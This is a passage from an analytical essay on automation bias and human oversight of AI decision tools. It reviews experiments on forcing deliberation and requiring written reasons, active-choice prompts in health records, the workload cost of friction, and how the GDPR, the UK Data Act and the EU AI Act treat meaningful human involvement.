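Online workers paid a few dollars to judge meals have little reason to check an AI carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Interfaces that force deliberation may therefore have less bias to correct among professionals. A later experiment with doctors, however, found plenty of misplaced reliance, which forcing deliberation did not reduce.

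Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026). They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, a design that had slightly improved accuracy in Green and Chen's experiment.

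In the last ten recordings, participants who judged first gave the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The judge-first group's initial answers had not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, so they were switching from correct answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the software. Only six of the 48 said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable.

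With 24 people in each group, the 13-point gap is an imprecise estimate. The last recordings also came with images that didn't match the sound, which may have confused people. A log of both answers would at least have shown that people who judged first dropped correct diagnoses.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three designs meant to force deliberation did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. An office might therefore do better to show the relevant page of the file beside the recommendation than to add a delay.

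In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about the plan an AI follows when it writes a document. Their 214 participants reviewed five plans and drafts, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, some took a quiz about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if a critical step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

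According to the abstract, the quiz about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but none of the designs differed significantly from the control group in how many errors people missed. The only clear difference was between the quiz and the what-if questions. In a second analysis, adjusted for participants' traits and the tasks, people who took the quiz were less accurate than the control group. Both the tasks and the designs rank in the opposite order from the first analysis, so right and wrong answers may have been swapped in one of the two. Until Ghosh and colleagues explain the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence for or against the quiz. Participants did not find the tasks significantly more demanding with forcing than without it. They rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, although it had no clear effect on the errors they caught.

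### Requiring a reason for either answer

*Think Before You Accept* reports a more promising result from the two groups of students that the study's technical fault did not affect. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were deliberately flawed. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and the other three recommended an irrelevant data source, a faulty inference and an unsuitable structure. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other group of 64 also had to write a reason for each decision.

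| | Decision only | Decision with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who did not accept all eight | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

The students who gave reasons were better at telling good suggestions from bad, with a signal-detection sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3, compared with 0.5 for the other group. By contrast, Beck and colleagues' participants who had to type only when they rejected a figure accepted more incorrect figures.

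These results also show that an override rate is a poor measure of review quality. Because half of the suggestions were flawed, students who gave reasons overrode more suggestions overall, about 37% compared with 27% for those who did not. If only one suggestion in ten had been flawed and students had behaved the same way, those who gave reasons would have had the lower override rate, 18.5% compared with 20.6%, while still catching far more of the errors. Their rate would have been lower because they accepted more of the sound suggestions, a difference that could be due to chance.

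In *Think Before You Accept*, additional clicks alone seem to have made little difference. Of the students who could accept every suggestion at once, 32% did, and almost the same share of those who had to decide on each one separately accepted them all. The paper attributes the benefit to having to put a reason into words, but the experiment can't separate that effect from those of the extra time or the hint that some suggestions might be wrong.

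Many students gave weak reasons. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some rejected all four suggestions with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". Of the 24 students who rejected the invented theory because it didn't suit their argument, 18 gave no other reason and seem not to have noticed that it was false. In a planted-error test, their rejections would count as catching the error. Students who did notice often relied on what they already knew about theories of learning, so written reasons may mainly help people who already know enough about the subject. The published results don't cover what students thought of the requirement.

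### Active choice and written reasons in health records

Hospitals have tested active choice for longer, mostly to prompt care that doctors might otherwise forget. Patel, Volpp and colleagues (2017), in *Using Active Choice Within the Electronic Health Record to Increase Influenza Vaccination Rates*, studied a prompt for staff at a University of Pennsylvania practice to accept or cancel an order for a flu vaccine. Vaccination rose 6.6 percentage points more there than at comparison practices (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 8.1).

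Kim, Day and colleagues (2018) found in *Variations in Influenza Vaccination by Clinic Appointment Time and an Active Choice Intervention* that vaccination rates fell between morning and late afternoon. An active choice prompt raised the rates but did not remove the decline. By late afternoon, doctors may have been tired or running late, and patients may have been in more of a hurry.

Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues (2019) studied a similar prompt for cancer screening. Orders rose by about 22 percentage points for breast screening and 14 for colorectal screening, but the share of patients who completed a test did not clearly change. In a randomised trial with 82 cardiologists, Adusumalli, Kanter and colleagues (2021) found that active choice had no clear overall effect on statin prescribing, though it helped among patients who already had heart or artery disease. These studies measured orders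 and treatment, so they provide little evidence about how long the prompts took or whether staff liked them.

Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested a prompt that asked clinicians for a written justification only when they prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection. The trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. The software put the justification in the patient's record, or "no justification given" if the clinician left it blank. Clinicians could avoid the note by cancelling the prescription.

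For illnesses that antibiotics don't help, such as colds and flu, the prescribing rate fell from 23.2% to 5.2% at practices with this prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% at control practices. The prompt therefore accounted for an estimated 7 points of the 18-point fall. The trial counted only visits with certain diagnoses, so clinicians could also have lowered the rate by recording a different diagnosis. Return visits for possible bacterial infections were more common than in the control group only at practices that combined the prompt with emails comparing clinicians' prescribing (about 1.4% against 0.4%). The trial didn't measure how much time the prompt took or how clinicians felt about it.

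The improvement depended on the prompt staying in place. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017) followed the practices for a year after the researchers switched the prompt off. Their prescribing rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while the control practices' rate continued to fall. Clinicians were more likely responding to the effort of typing or the thought of colleagues reading the note than learning when antibiotics are useful, since the effect of learning should have lasted longer.

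Like the Polish profiling screen, this prompt makes one answer harder to give than the other, but guidelines had already established which answer was usually wrong. An office that doesn't know which of its software's recommendations are wrong has no such basis for making them harder to reject.

### The cost of equal friction

When users must give a reason for accepting as well as for rejecting, most of the extra work goes into recommendations that were right. The students who gave reasons took about 22 seconds longer per suggestion. At that rate, a caseworker with 1,000 recommendations a month would need another six hours. If 50 of her recommendations are wrong and the requirement helps her catch an additional 24% of them, as it did for the students, she would catch 12 more errors, or one for every half hour of extra work. That time is well spent if each error would stop a family's income,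 but not if it would misfile a letter.

The benefit may also shrink with practice. Students wrote eight reasons once, but a caseworker would write thousands and could soon be pasting "I agree", much as the doctors in Riyadh typed "CCCC". Checking everything can also be tiresome. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every one, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look at borderline grades, or at places where they had learned the AI was weak.

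Many designers therefore propose reserving prompts for high-impact actions. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) suggest requiring a person's approval for an AI agent's most consequential actions, but warn that people may approve without looking. If the caseworker had to give reasons only for the 50 decisions that could stop a payment, the extra work would take about 18 minutes a month instead of six hours.

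The proposal depends on sorting the cases correctly. If the software's own risk score decides which cases need a prompt, an error that makes a serious case look trivial will also remove the prompt. Allegheny's faulty database queries could have had this effect. A safer rule would use facts that don't depend on the prediction, such as how much money is at stake or whether anyone can reverse the decision. The office would also need to review a random sample of the unprompted cases, and it shouldn't count unprompted cases as staff agreement with the software.

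### What counts as human involvement in law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Article 22 doesn't apply if a caseworker's click makes the decision partly human, so organisations have a strong reason to argue that a click is enough.

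European data protection authorities wrote in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation that routinely applies the software's output, with no real influence from its staff, is still making automated decisions.

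In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), about a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. How often people follow a score can therefore matter legally, but the Court of Justice set no rate above which human involvement stops counting.

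In its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, written before the latest change in the law, the UK's ICO advises organisations to monitor how often and why reviewers accept or reject the software's output. If reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A low override rate is therefore a warning sign, but an organisation can answer it with other evidence, such as records of which files staff opened. If regulators treated a low rate as proof that reviewers weren't assessing cases, managers could get around the rule by telling staff to reject a few more.

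The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts. The Act allows more automated decisions than before, though it keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People subject to significant automated decisions must be told about them and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A caseworker's click can still determine whether someone gets these protections, so the unequal buttons in the IPIC complaint matter.

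Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used for public benefits, immigration and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias and to "disregard, override or reverse" the output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

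These duties don't yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest standard. The students in *Think Before You Accept* saw a notice that AI content can include mistakes, yet those who only had to decide still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions. Article 14 also doesn't specify how much effort an override may take. A regulator could argue that a reject button hidden two screens away prevents effective oversight, but the text doesn't require accepting and rejecting to be equally easy. Neither the European guidelines nor the ICO's guidance treats a difference in effort as evidence in itself of ineffective oversight,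 although the ICO asks for interfaces that support human review.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed tools

Ben Green, who ran the early laboratory test with Chen, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require, so requiring a human reviewer gives false reassurance. A government can adopt a tool too inaccurate or unfair to use alone by promising that staff will correct it, and when they don't, the staff are blamed instead of the agency or the company that built the tool.

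Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm as proposed. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead.

Supporters of human oversight can reply that it fails under conditions that organisations can change. Faas and colleagues list four requirements from earlier research: overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can undermine), and the motivation to do the job properly. Allegheny's staff, who could check the original records, corrected many of the tool's mistakes. Without human reviewers, those families would have been left with the wrong scores.

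This reply is a stronger answer to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms than to the claim about legitimacy. A rule that only requires a reviewer lets an agency take credit for oversight even if those conditions don't exist. Schlicker and colleagues also doubt that individual doctors can be the main safeguard, and suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility by monitoring the software's errors across many patients. Green's proposal would still allow human review where an agency had tested it. Under it, the Polish ministry would have had to show in advance that clerks could recognise a wrong profile in a five-minute interview.
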